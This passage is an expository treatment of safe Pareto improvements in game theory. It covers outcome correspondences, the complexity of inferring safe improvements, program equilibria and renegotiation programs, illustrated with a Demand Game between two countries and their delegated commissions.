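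The restriction to reduced games has a similar purpose. It keeps actions that nobody would take from determining how two games correspond. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two versions of Rock–Paper–Scissors in which each player has a fourth action, resigning. In the first version, a player who resigns also pays the opponent $10 if the opponent played Rock, and in the second, if the opponent played Paper. Resigning is strictly dominated, but it breaks the game's symmetry, so the only isomorphism from the first version to the second maps Rock to Paper. If Assumption 2 covered games with dominated actions, representatives who played Rock in the first version would have to play Paper in the second. But by Assumption 1, they play both versions exactly as they play ordinary Rock–Paper–Scissors, so they must play the same action in each.

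Later papers state the assumption in looser terms. Sauerberg and Oesterheld collect everything that any isomorphism φ could produce into one set,

Φ(a) = {φ(a) : φ is an isomorphism from G to G′},

and assume only that the new outcome belongs to it. Which isomorphism applies may then depend on how the representatives happen to play. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer go further and let the new outcome combine one player's action under one isomorphism with the other player's action under another. The difference shows up in two copies of Rock–Paper–Scissors. If the default outcome is that both play Rock, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version leads to one of the three ties in the other copy, but the 2025 version allows any of the nine outcomes. That makes room for representatives who relabel the actions without consulting each other, at the price of no longer guaranteeing that a tie stays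 a tie. When there is only one isomorphism, as in the Demand Game, all the versions agree.

### The proof for the Demand Game

With both assumptions in hand, the argument for the DL–RL instructions takes three steps.

First, four applications of Assumption 1 remove DL and RL, which DM strictly dominates, from Aliceland's options and then from Bobbesia's. Composing the four correspondences gives G ∼Φ R, where R is the reduced game and Φ keeps only the outcomes in which both countries are armed.

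Assumption 2 can relate R to G′, the game that the new instructions create, only if neither game contains a strictly dominated action. In R, DM is better than RM against RM (2 instead of 1) and worse against DM (−3 instead of 0), so neither dominates the other. The commissions have the same payoffs in G′, so neither DL nor RL dominates the other. Replacing DM with DL and RM with RL is an isomorphism, with λ_i = 1 and c_i = 0 for both players. It is the only one, because any isomorphism must map each player's unique worst outcome in R to that player's unique worst outcome in G′. Hence R ∼Ψ G′, where Ψ makes this replacement.

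Finally, compose the two, which gives G ∼Ψ∘Φ G′, and check each outcome that can occur by the countries' own payoffs:

| Default outcome in G | Outcome in G′ | Commissions' payoffs in G′ | Countries' payoffs by default | Countries' payoffs in G′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RM, RM) | (RL, RL) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (RM, DM) | (RL, DL) | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| (DM, RM) | (DL, RL) | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
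| (DM, DM) | (DL, DL) | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, so the correspondence is Pareto-improving and G′ is an SPI on G.

### Every isomorphism has the same effect on payoffs

If there are several isomorphisms between two games, Assumption 2 does not specify which one the representatives follow. However, either all of the isomorphisms make the change an improvement or none do.

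Take two isomorphisms Φ and Ψ from G to G′, and a player i. If player i gets the same payoff in every outcome of G, it also gets a single payoff throughout G′, and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let y_min and y_max be the player's lowest and highest payoffs in G, and x_min and x_max those in G′. Rescaling by a positive factor preserves the order of payoffs, so every isomorphism sends worst outcomes to worst outcomes and best to best. Its constants must therefore satisfy

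y_min = λ_i x_min + c_i and y_max = λ_i x_max + c_i.

These two equations have exactly one solution, with λ_i = (y_max − y_min)/(x_max − x_min), and it depends on the games alone. Φ and Ψ thus share the same constants, and for every outcome a,

u′_i(Φ(a)) = (u_i(a) − c_i)/λ_i = u′_i(Ψ(a)).

If the players play the new game themselves and really receive the payoffs in its table, this settles the matter. With delegation one more step is necessary, because u′ is what the commissions care about and the countries judge the result by u. Suppose Φ is Pareto-improving by u. For any outcome a of G, let a* be the outcome that Φ sends to Ψ(a). Since Φ(a*) and Ψ(a) are the same outcome and the constants are the same, u(a*) = u(a). Therefore

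u(Ψ(a)) = u(Φ(a*)) ≥ u(a*) = u(a),

and Ψ is Pareto-improving too. If Φ makes some player strictly better off somewhere, so does Ψ.

The conclusion in the delegated case is slightly weaker. For example, the reduced game might be Rock–Paper–Scissors, and the new game might offer a copy of it in which every outcome is worth 1 more to both countries, except the tie at Rock, which is worth 2 more. All three isomorphisms are improvements, but each matches a different old tie with the new tie at Rock, so the parliaments can be sure that they gain but not how much.

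### A book of games

Two plausible assumptions can contradict each other, as the attempt to include weak dominance showed. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that their two assumptions are consistent by describing a pair of representatives who satisfy both.

Each representative owns a book. Every page describes one game without strictly dominated actions, numbers the actions, and recommends one of them to the book's owner. Every such game is isomorphic to the game on exactly one page, so the book generally needs infinitely many pages. Alice's and Bob's books contain the same games but may give different advice.

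Before playing a game, Alice removes strictly dominated actions until none remain. She then finds the page that matches the reduced game, uses an isomorphism to translate her actions into the numbers on the page, and plays the recommended action. If several isomorphisms work, she and Bob use the same fixed procedure to pick one.

Assumption 1 holds because a game with a strictly dominated action and the same game without it have the same reduced version, so both lead Alice and Bob to the same advice. Assumption 2 holds because two isomorphic reduced games lead to the same page. Translating the outcome of the first game into the page's numbers, and those numbers into actions of the second game, gives the outcome of the second game. Each translation is an isomorphism, so the two combined are also an isomorphism. This relies on Alice and Bob sharing a procedure, because if Alice translated Rock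 as 1 and Bob translated it as 2, each would be following an isomorphism, but their actions together might not follow one.

The construction does not solve the equilibrium selection problem. Both books may recommend DM on the page for Chicken, and then Alice and Bob go to war by default and play (DL, DL) under the new instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer only sketch the argument, because a full proof would have to specify exactly which games and kinds of action are allowed. The sketch gives good reason to think that the assumptions are compatible, but it does not show that real commissions behave like owners of such books, and most objections to the framework concern whether they do.

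### Labels and focal points

Thomas Schelling observed that people often coordinate on an outcome because something about it stands out, even if that feature doesn't affect anyone's payoff. Isomorphic games can differ in the names and settings of their actions, so players who rely on such cues may play them differently.

The Demand Game could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose Aliceland has a long record of winning border disputes, so if both countries arm, everybody expects Bobbesia to give way, and it does. The default is (DM, RM), worth 2 to Aliceland. Suppose also that when leaders meet in person, custom requires the younger to defer to the older, and Bobbesia has the older leader. The commissions then play (RL, DL) under the new instructions, so Aliceland gets 0 and loses the desert, even though the payoff tables match perfectly.

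This problem remains even when the representatives are competent. They have good reason to use a cue that both sides can see, since doing so may keep them out of a war.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that if context affects play, it belongs in the description of the game. Assumption 2 then either doesn't apply to two games with different contexts, or applies only after one translates the context along with the actions. They don't formalize this idea, and for the rest of their paper they assume there is no relevant context.

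Under this reply the theorems still hold, but the parliaments have to judge whether leaders and armies carry different associations for their commissions. They might reduce the danger by translating the context explicitly, for instance by telling both commissions to disregard the leaders' ages and to give past border disputes the weight they would have had with armies. But how strongly labels influence people whose interests conflict is an empirical question, and comparing payoff tables will not answer it. An improvement that relies only on Assumption 1, such as the one for the Prisoner's Dilemma, avoids this objection because it does not require anybody to play two games alike.

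### Representatives who roll new dice

A second difficulty arises even if Alice and Bob ignore labels. Suppose each demands the desert with probability 1/4, as in Chicken's random equilibrium, and rolls new dice for every game. The outcomes of the two games can then differ even though the probabilities are the same. For example, Alice and Bob might have played (DM, RM) in the original game but play (RL, DL) in the new one.

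This would happen often. By default, Aliceland gets 2 with probability 3/16 and 1 with probability 9/16. In the new game it gets 2 with probability 3/16, 1 with probability 10/16 and 0 with probability 3/16. If the two sets of dice are independent, Aliceland ends up worse off than it would have been with probability

(3/16)(13/16) + (9/16)(3/16) = 66/256,

or about 26 per cent. Taken literally, the definition of an SPI fails.

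One answer is to randomize beforehand. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that a book with fixed advice is implausible for a game like Rock–Paper–Scissors, and suggest imagining that the advice was randomized when the book was printed. For repeated use, each page could contain a long list of random actions, like the books of random numbers that the RAND Corporation once published. The same random draw then determines play in both games, so the outcomes correspond with certainty. Software representatives could do this by reading their random numbers from a stored sequence.

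The other answer is to treat the dice as ordinary luck and require only that no country's expected payoff falls. Suppose Alice demands with probability p and Bob, independently, with probability q, and that these probabilities are the same in both games. The new instructions change the countries' payoffs only when both demand, and then each country gains 4. Each country's expected gain is therefore 4pq, which is never negative, so the parliaments still don't need to forecast how bold their commissions will be. They do lose the guarantee that no country will ever do worse than it would have done with the dice rolled in the other game. A country that judges gambles by expected payoff has little reason to mind, because it only ever sees one of the two sets of dice.

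### Bolder demands once conflict is harmless

Players who know that a clash no longer leads to war might demand more, just as insured people may take less care. This objection applies differently to the commissions than to the countries behind them.

The commissions' instructions are meant to remove the temptation. Alice has to treat (DL, DL) as worth −3, so if she truly values it that way, a clash is as bad for her as a war. But if she secretly acts on her country's real payoffs, DL strictly dominates RL for her, as it would if the parliaments had only banned armies, so she always plays DL. If Bob follows his own instructions and expects this, he plays RL to avoid his −3, and Aliceland takes the desert. Assumption 2 therefore requires that each side can verify what the other side's representative wants. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this takes a great deal of insight into how a representative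 makes decisions, and consider it infeasible when people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions.

The countries' side of the problem remains even if both commissions are perfectly obedient. Suppose that by default both parliaments would have appointed cautious commissions, which would have played (RM, RM) for a payoff of 1 each. Knowing that war can no longer happen, Aliceland appoints a belligerent commission instead, and the result is (DL, RL). Bobbesia gets 0 instead of 1, so it would have been better off if nobody had thought of the scheme. Yet the two assumptions still hold for the commissions that are actually playing, and the new instructions are still an SPI for them.

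The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two conditions that Bobbesia might impose before it agrees to take part. Participation independence requires Aliceland to make the same demands it would have made if Bobbesia had refused. Foreknowledge independence requires Aliceland to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, when it set them, that Bobbesia would refuse. A player can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might demand 60 per cent of a disputed resource whether or not the other side takes part, when it would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. The belligerent commission could be another example, because Aliceland appoints it in the expectation that Bobbesia will agree, and the commission will be just as belligerent if Bobbesia does not.

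Participation independence guarantees that Bobbesia does no worse by agreeing than by refusing, once Aliceland has made its choice. For players who choose programs independently of each other, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that under certain conditions on their beliefs, each prefers a program that can renegotiate a bad outcome to one that cannot. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains one of these conditions roughly as follows: a player who offers a better fallback only to those who do not bargain harder in response should not expect others to bargain harder. That expectation is reasonable if the others examine the terms of the offer, but less so if they bargain harder merely because someone uses safe Pareto improvements. The Center considers it unsettled whether foreknowledge independence is also necessary.

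## Deriving improvements from other assumptions

Besides dominance and isomorphism, other knowledge about the players could also supply outcome correspondences. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what follows from any given list of correspondences. In their model, a principal picks the game that a group of agents will play. The principal could be the friend who decides whether Alice and Bob play Chicken, the two parliaments acting together, or an official writing the rules of an auction.

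### Games as variables

The formalism comes from constraint satisfaction, the part of computer science that deals with puzzles like sudoku, where every cell needs a value and some values cannot go together. A binary constraint structure consists of

- a set of variables, here one for each game;
- a finite set of possible values for each variable, here the game's outcomes;
- a set of constraints, each of which lists the pairs of values that two variables may take together. Here each constraint is an outcome correspondence: G ∼Φ G′ allows a in G and a′ in G′ together exactly when a′ is in Φ(a).

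An assignment gives each variable one value, and it satisfies the structure if it obeys every constraint. A satisfying assignment therefore describes one way the agents might play all the games, consistent with everything the principal believes about them.

Write v_G for the outcome that an assignment gives to G, and ⪰ for the principal's ranking of outcomes across all the games. Then G′ is a safe improvement on G if

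v_G′ ⪰ v_G in every satisfying assignment,

and a strict one if v_G′ ≻ v_G in every satisfying assignment. The ranking may leave some pairs of outcomes uncompared. The Pareto ranking does so whenever one player gains and another loses, and with that ranking a safe improvement is a safe Pareto improvement.

### From Γ_a to Γ_c

Oesterheld and Conitzer open with three versions of Chicken. Here they are with the payoffs of the reduced Demand Game, Alice choosing the row. In Γ_a, Alice has an extra action C′:

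| Γ_a | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **D** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |
| **C′** | 0, 1 | −1, 9 |

Γ_b is the same game without C′. In Γ_c the actions are called E and F, and each payoff x in Γ_b has become 2x + 4:

| Γ_c | E | F |
|---|---|---|
| **E** | 6, 6 | 4, 8 |
| **F** | 8, 4 | −2, −2 |

C strictly dominates C′, so the principal assumes that Alice and Bob play Γ_a as they play Γ_b. Γ_b and Γ_c are isomorphic, so the principal also assumes that C in one goes with E in the other, and D with F. Composing the two correspondences links Γ_a to Γ_c:

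| Outcome in Γ_a | In Γ_b | In Γ_c | Payoffs in Γ_a | Payoffs in Γ_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C) | (C, C) | (E, E) | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |
| (C, D) | (C, D) | (E, F) | 0, 2 | 4, 8 |
| (D, C) | (D, C) | (F, E) | 2, 0 | 8, 4 |
| (D, D) | (D, D) | (F, F) | −3, −3 | −2, −2 |
| (C′, C) or (C′, D) | none | none | | |

The structure has four satisfying assignments, one for each of the first four rows. In all four, both players do better in Γ_c than in Γ_a, so Γ_c is a strict safe Pareto improvement on Γ_a. No satisfying assignment contains the outcome (C′, D), so it doesn't matter that Bob's payoff of 9 there is higher than anything he can get in Γ_c.

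### Rankings other than Pareto

In a game Γ_d that replaces Γ_c, Alice's payoffs again become 2x + 4, but Bob's become x − 1. Γ_d is still isomorphic to Γ_b, since isomorphism lets each player's payoffs change separately. It is not a safe Pareto improvement on Γ_a, because Bob gets 1 less in every case. But it is a strict safe improvement on Γ_a for a principal who ranks outcomes by Alice's payoff alone, and Γ_a is a strict safe improvement on Γ_d for one who ranks them by Bob's.

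A principal might also care about the sum of the two payoffs, if they are in money. The four possible totals in Γ_a are 2, 2, 2 and −6, and the matching totals in Γ_d are 6, 5, 7 and −6. The total never falls, so Γ_d is a safe improvement by this ranking, though not a strict one.

The ranking can be unrelated to what the agents want. For example, the parliaments rank outcomes by their countries' payoffs, not by the payoffs in the commissions' instructions.

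Oesterheld and Conitzer also see a use for safe improvements in mechanism design, the study of rules (for an auction, say) that lead self-interested players to a result the designer wants. When the rules create a game with several equilibria, designers often judge the rules by the best or the worst equilibrium. New rules can have a better best equilibrium and a better worst one and still produce a worse result, if the players would have reached the best equilibrium under the old rules but reach the worst under the new ones. A safe improvement excludes this possibility.

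### A correspondence between games that are not isomorphic

The following two games have no dominated actions and are not isomorphic, so the standard assumptions imply nothing about them. Both are versions of the Stag Hunt, in which H gives the highest payoff if both players choose it and L is the cautious choice.

| First game | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **L** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

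| Second game | H | L |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **L** | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

Every change from the first game to the second makes H more attractive relative to L. The row player gets 1 more from H whatever the column player does. The column player gets 1 more from H if the row player chooses L, and 1 less from L if the row player chooses H. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore propose that a player who would choose H in the first game would also choose H in the second, while a player who would choose L in the first might choose either in the second.

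This is not yet enough for a safe Pareto improvement. If both agents would have chosen L, worth 7 each, one of them might now switch to H alone, which leaves them with 1 and 3 or with 4 and 1. But suppose the principal also assumes that the agents always play a Nash equilibrium without randomizing. This assumption links a game to itself by mapping each such equilibrium to itself and every other outcome to the empty set. Both games have just two such equilibria, (H, H) and (L, L). If the first game would end in (H, H), so does the second, and the payoffs go from 8, 8 to 9, 8. If the first would end in (L, L), the second ends in (L, L) or (H, H), and neither agent is worse off. The second game is therefore a safe Pareto improvement on the first.

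Both assumptions are open to doubt. The first game offers an equal split at (H, H) and the second does not, which could matter to players who look for a focal point. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the equilibrium assumption questionable in games with several equilibria, and include it mainly as an illustration. This assumption would also make the DL–RL instructions pointless in the Demand Game, because it rules out war, and the instructions change nobody's payoff in the two remaining outcomes.

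### How hard the inference is

One can list the satisfying assignments when there are three games, but with many games there may be far too many to list. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the general problem is co-NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given two games, a ranking and a finite structure that at least one assignment satisfies, whether one game is a safe improvement on the other.

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is one satisfying assignment in which the new outcome is not at least as good as the old one. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The same result holds for deciding whether a collection contains any safe improvement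 on a given game, and whether it contains two games, one of which safely improves on the other.

The proof turns an arbitrary constraint puzzle into a question about two games. In the first game, the players coordinate on an outcome with payoffs (4, 0) or one with payoffs (2, 1). The second game has a single outcome, with payoffs (3, 2). Both players prefer (3, 2) to (2, 1), but the first player prefers (4, 0) to (3, 2), so the second game is a safe Pareto improvement on the first exactly when (4, 0) can never occur. Each variable of the puzzle becomes another game, with one equilibrium for each value the variable can take and one spare equilibrium. The constraints tie (4, 0) to the equilibria that represent values and (2, 1) to the spare ones. The outcome (4, 0) can therefore occur only if the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether the second game is safe also decides whether the puzzle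 is solvable.

The problem stays co-NP-complete even when the constraints include everything that the two standard assumptions imply, the ranking is the Pareto ranking or one player's, and the size of each game is limited. But nobody would arrive at the constraints in the proof by looking at payoff tables. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that they could come from context, such as knowledge of which equilibria stand out to the players.

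### A conclusion that chaining misses

The natural method is to compose and intersect correspondences until nothing new appears. This takes polynomial time, because n games of at most m outcomes each have at most n²m² allowed pairs to start with, and every round except the last deletes at least one. Since the problem is co-NP-complete, the method must miss some valid conclusions unless P = NP.

Small examples show that it misses some in any case. Suppose a game G ends with payoffs of either 1, 1 or 3, 3, and a game G′ with either 2, 2 or 4, 4. G′ is better for both players unless G would give 3, 3 and G′ would give 2, 2. The principal also has beliefs about two other games, S and T, with three outcomes each:

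| If | then S ends in | and T ends in |
|---|---|---|
| G gives 3, 3 | s₁ or s₃ | t₁ or t₂ |
| G′ gives 2, 2 | s₂ or s₃ | t₂ or t₃ |
| S ends in s₃ | | t₁ or t₃ |

All other combinations are possible. G could give 3, 3 while G′ gave 2, 2 only if S ended in s₃ and T in t₂, but s₃ excludes t₂. G′ is therefore a strict safe Pareto improvement on G.

Composition cannot establish this. Going from G to G′ through S does not rule out the bad combination, since s₃ is compatible with both halves of it. Going through T also fails to rule it out, because of t₂. Deriving the contradiction requires considering S and T together, but composition never involves more than three games. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with the same structure and slightly larger games, and prove that such gaps also occur among normal-form games when the constraints include the standard assumptions.

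No set of rules that each combine a limited number of correspondences can find every valid conclusion. For example, if four countries all border one another, three colours are not enough to give every pair of neighbours different colours. But any two differently coloured countries leave a colour for a third, so reasoning about three countries at a time does not reveal the problem. Similarly, with n countries that all border one another and n − 1 colours, reasoning about fewer than n countries at a time does not reveal it.

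### When chaining is enough

Chaining does find everything if the constraints are max-closed. Constraints are max-closed if the outcomes of each game can be ordered so that whenever a constraint allows the pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), it also allows (max(x₁, x₂), max(y₁, y₂)). This order is unrelated to anyone's preferences over the outcomes.

The colouring puzzle fails this condition. If blue ranks above red in both countries, the allowed pairs red–blue and blue–red would require blue–blue, which is forbidden. Every other choice of orders leads to a similar problem. By contrast, a one-to-one correspondence between two games is max-closed if matching outcomes have the same position in the two orders.

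Jeavons and Cooper, who introduced max-closedness in 1995, showed that when it holds, chaining always detects when constraints contradict each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend this result by showing that chaining also finds every conclusion about a pair of games that follows from the constraints. They show that if chaining does not rule out a pair of outcomes a and b, some satisfying assignment contains both. For every other game, this assignment uses the lower of the highest outcome compatible with a and the highest outcome compatible with b. Max-closedness ensures that these choices are compatible with one another.

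For any finite set of games, the constraints from dominance, isomorphism, pure equilibrium and the Stag Hunt comparison are max-closed, alone or together. A principal who relies only on these constraints can therefore find every safe improvement in a given list of games in polynomial time.

If the order leaves some outcomes uncompared but any two still have a least upper bound, chaining can miss improvements but still detects contradictions. The principal can then look for improvements indirectly, by supposing that a bad combination occurs and checking whether a contradiction follows. This also works in the example with S and T, where fixing G at 3, 3 and G′ at 2, 2 forces s₃ and t₂, and chaining then leads to a contradiction.

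The parliaments in the Demand Game can choose from infinitely many subset games, since they can assign any utilities they like. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any correspondence that follows from infinitely many constraints already follows from finitely many of them, provided each game has finitely many outcomes. (If there are uncountably many games, the proof uses the axiom of choice.) So chaining also finds every correspondence that follows from the assumptions here. The search can still be hard, because the principal can't go through infinitely many games one by one.

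### Wrong assumptions

If no assignment satisfies the constraints, every game is trivially a safe improvement on every other. The weak-dominance assumption would have had this effect. Chaining detects such contradictions when the constraints are max-closed, but it cannot detect an assumption that is consistent but false.

Suppose Bob swerves in Γ_b but drives on in Γ_c because the larger prizes make him bolder. If Alice drives on in both games, the players get −2 each in Γ_c instead of 2 and 0 in Γ_b, so both are worse off. A principal who thinks this possible should add (F, F) to the outcomes that correspond to (D, C), and then Γ_c no longer counts as safe.

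The principal could instead add another 4 to every payoff in Γ_c and assume only that Alice never plays C′, which is a weaker assumption. A crash would then be worth 2 to each player, the most either can get in Γ_a without C′. The new game would therefore be a safe Pareto improvement however Alice and Bob play it, as long as that assumption holds.

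## Program games and contracts that make the instructions binding

The DL–RL instructions work only if both parliaments give them. If Aliceland orders Alice to leave the army at home whatever Bobbesia does, Bobbesia can order Bob to play DM, which gives Bobbesia 5 and Aliceland −5 whether Alice plays DL or RL. Each parliament therefore needs an order that takes effect only if the other side's order matches it. Game theorists have a standard model that makes sense of such orders, despite the apparent circularity of each depending on the other.

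### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player writes a computer program instead of choosing an action, and all the players submit their programs at the same time. Every program receives the text of the others and returns an action in the original game, and the players get the payoffs of the resulting outcome. If c = (c_1, …, c_n) are the programs and exec(c) is the outcome they produce, player i's payoff is

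U_i(c) = E[u_i(exec(c))],

where E stands for the average over any randomness in the programs. This is an ordinary game whose actions happen to be programs, and its Nash equilibria are called program equilibria. The programs have to finish running when they read one another, which the literature usually just assumes.

In the best-known example, both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate, so each player gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 2, so neither gains by switching. The comparison is literal, so a program with one extra space counts as different, and the players have to agree on the exact text. Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the idea to an unpublished 1984 paper by Preston McAfee.

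Moshe Tennenholtz turned the example into a general theorem in 2004. It relies on the threat point, the lowest payoff that the other players can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible:

v_i = min over σ_−i of max over σ_i of u_i(σ_i, σ_−i).

Here σ_i is player i's strategy and σ_−i the strategies of the others, who may each randomize independently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the threat point is 2, the payoff from defecting against a defector. In the Demand Game it is 0. The worst Bobbesia can do to Aliceland is play DM, and Aliceland's best reply is RM, which gives it a payoff of 0.

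Tennenholtz proved that some program equilibrium has the payoffs x if the players can produce x in the original game by each choosing a strategy, possibly a random one, and if x_i ≥ v_i for every player i. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma construction, everyone submits a program that plays its part in producing x if all the programs match, and otherwise helps to keep the deviating player at the threat point.

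In the Demand Game, the theorem allows (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) and many other profiles, but gives the parliaments no reason to pick any particular one. Suppose Aliceland submits the program that leads to (2, 0), and Bobbesia the one that leads to (0, 2). The texts differ, so each program punishes the other country by playing DM. The result is war, even though each program belongs to a peaceful equilibrium.

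### Leaving the choice to the representatives

Oesterheld and Conitzer add the instruction "play Π_i(G′)" to the programming language, where G′ can be any subset game. When a program reaches this instruction, player i's representative picks an action for G′, and the program returns that action. Ordinary delegation is the one-line program "play Π_i(G)".

Each parliament can now submit a program that plays Π_i(G′), where G′ is the DL–RL game, if the other program is identical, and plays DM otherwise. With human commissions, a pair of employment contracts could have the same effect. Aliceland's contract would pay Alice according to the DL–RL table if Bobbesia's contract with Bob contained the matching clause. Software representatives could use smart contracts, which are programs on a public blockchain that anyone can inspect. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a case in which countries negotiating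 over the climate pass bills that bind them only if other countries' bills contain certain terms.

The general version of the program works for any number of players. It takes the player's own number i as an input, so that everybody can submit exactly the same text, and then follows these steps:

1. Compare all the submitted programs.
2. If they are identical, play Π_i(G′).
3. If player j's program differs from the others, play i's part in holding j to the threat point v_j.

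Several combinations of strategies may hold j to v_j, so the program also needs a fixed rule for choosing among them.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in Theorem 1 that, for any SPI G′ on a game G, the program game has an equilibrium in which the representatives play G′ if the default Π(G) gives every player at least their threat point on average.

For the proof, suppose everyone submits the program above. The programs match, so the outcome is Π(G′). If player i submits something else, the other programs hold i to the threat point, so i gets at most v_i on average. Hence

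U_i(after deviating) ≤ v_i ≤ E[u_i(Π(G))] ≤ E[u_i(Π(G′))].

The second inequality is the theorem's condition on the default, and the third holds because G′ is an SPI. So player i gains nothing by deviating.

The condition fails if each commission is sure the other will yield, because they then go to war and each country gets −3, which is below the threat point of 0. The proof still holds for the Demand Game, because it only needs the improved game to give each player at least v_i, and no country gets less than 0 under the DL–RL instructions. If a clash between unarmed leaders gave each country −1 instead of 1, the instructions would still be an SPI. But if the commissions were certain to clash, each country would get −1 and could do better by submitting a program that plays RM, which gets 0 against the other side's DM.

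The proof uses very little about SPIs. It would also work for a pair of programs that order both commissions to play RM, since that gives each country a payoff of 1. Theorem 1 therefore shows that an SPI can be stable once the parliaments have chosen it. The reason to choose it is still that they can compare it with the default without a forecast.

The punishment is also severe. In the Demand Game it is an invasion, so a typing error in one parliament's program could start a war. A milder program would respond to a mismatch with the default, "play Π_i(G)". This deters deviation if the default is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because a deviating player then gets no more than in the default, and the SPI gives at least that much. Otherwise, a player may gain by deviating. For example, if both commissions would cautiously have played RM, Bobbesia could submit "always play DM" and get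 2 instead of the 1 it would get under the SPI.

Comparing program texts avoids an infinite regress. If each program plays its part in the SPI only when the other would, and runs the other to find out, neither finishes. Other known solutions are for the programs to look for proofs about each other's behaviour, or to simulate each other but, with a small probability at each step, cooperate without simulating further.

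### Contracts that everyone has to sign

The players could also sign a single contract that takes effect only once all of them have signed. Suppose that if anyone refuses, the commissions play the original game just as they would have without the contract. Signing is then never worse than refusing, because a player's signature either changes nothing, if someone else has refused, or replaces Π(G) with Π(G′), which is at least as good. This argument doesn't rely on punishments or forecasts, but it does assume that refusing leads to the default. A parliament that expects a better contract if it holds out has a reason not to sign.

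Programs and contracts both require every player to be able to make a binding commitment that the others can verify before play. Sometimes one player's commitment is enough, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that the others can verify after the game.

### Changing what the representatives want

An older proposal makes cooperation stable by changing preferences, without conditional clauses. Amartya Sen suggested it in 1974 and Werner Raub developed it in 1990. In Raub's model, each player gives its representative a utility function, and each representative can see the others' functions before they play.

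Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma tells its representative to value defecting against a cooperator at 0 instead of 4. The representative then prefers to cooperate if the other does (3 instead of 0) and to defect if the other does (2 instead of 1). These are called Assurance Game preferences. If both representatives have them, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but cooperation is better for both players, so they can reasonably expect it. If only one representative has them, the other still defects, and the first anticipates this and defects too. Both players then get 2, the same as before. A player therefore loses nothing by giving its representative these preferences if the other player doesn't do the same, and does best to give them if it expects the other player to.

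This resembles the DL–RL instructions, which also give the representatives new utilities, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the new utilities serve a different purpose. Raub's preferences act as a conditional clause, because a representative who wants to match the other's action will cooperate only with a cooperator. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe his paper as arguably very early work on program equilibrium, with utility functions as the programming language. In the DL–RL game, the conditional programs provide the stability, and the new utilities reproduce the original dilemma.

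Raub also assumes that the players know what would happen by default, as they do in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sen and Raub's approach shows how to reach an outcome that everyone already knows is better. Aliceland and Bobbesia do not know how their commissions would play, so they cannot tell which outcomes would be better for both by comparing them with a known default.

### Players who act on their own forecasts

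Players who choose their programs independently may guess wrong about each other, as the owners in the meeting example did when each expected the other's assistant to give way. The result was a subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program maximizes that player's expected payoff given the player's beliefs about the other programs, which can be mistaken. DiGiovanni and colleagues examine when such players would choose programs that implement an SPI.

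Renegotiation programs generalize the code that moved the two assistants to the third slot whenever their original programs would have clashed. Each one contains a default program and a rule that maps every outcome to another that is at least as good for both players. The two players' rules can differ. If both rules give the same replacement for the outcome the default programs would produce, the renegotiation programs play that replacement. Otherwise, they play the default outcome.

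A player might worry that being willing to renegotiate will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by turning its program into the default of a renegotiation program, provided its beliefs meet two conditions:

- Whenever renegotiation does not take place, every program the player thinks it might face responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default inside it.
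- In the same circumstances, the player's own default, if it was an optimal choice, responds to another renegotiation program exactly as it would to the default inside that one.

Together, these conditions mean that nobody punishes a player merely for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a player who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate. This assumption matters because a player who is sure renegotiation will never succeed has nothing to gain from it.

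The result holds because the change never lowers the player's payoff against any program the player considers possible. If the other program does not renegotiate, or its rule leads to a different outcome, both sides act as they would have without the change. If both rules lead to the same outcome, the player gets at least as much as before. The change therefore cannot lower the player's expected payoff, however likely the player thinks each program is.

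The conditions rule out some behaviour. Suppose the second owner's assistant would accept slot 1 from a program that always insists on it, but would insist on slot 2 against any program able to renegotiate. If the first owner added the renegotiation code, the first owner's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 and the second owner's from 1 to 0, so it would be odd for the second owner to choose such an assistant program.

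### A guaranteed minimum

Two players willing to renegotiate may still disagree about the new outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. In their example, the countries have another unarmed action, DL′, and if both leaders choose it, Aliceland takes the desert peacefully. Aliceland wants the SPI to replace war with (DL′, DL′), while Bobbesia prefers (DL, DL). Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a parliament can still benefit, by avoiding war, if it accepts whichever SPI the other country demands, as long as no further safe improvement on that SPI is possible.

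DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not require a player to accept everything the other demands. In their second construction, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on how the other program chooses its own. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. They argue that agreeing on this rule does not create a new bargaining problem, because players can reach the same outcomes under any rule by announcing different sets.

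The guaranteed payoff is the Pareto meet minimum:

m_i = the lowest payoff that player i gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome.

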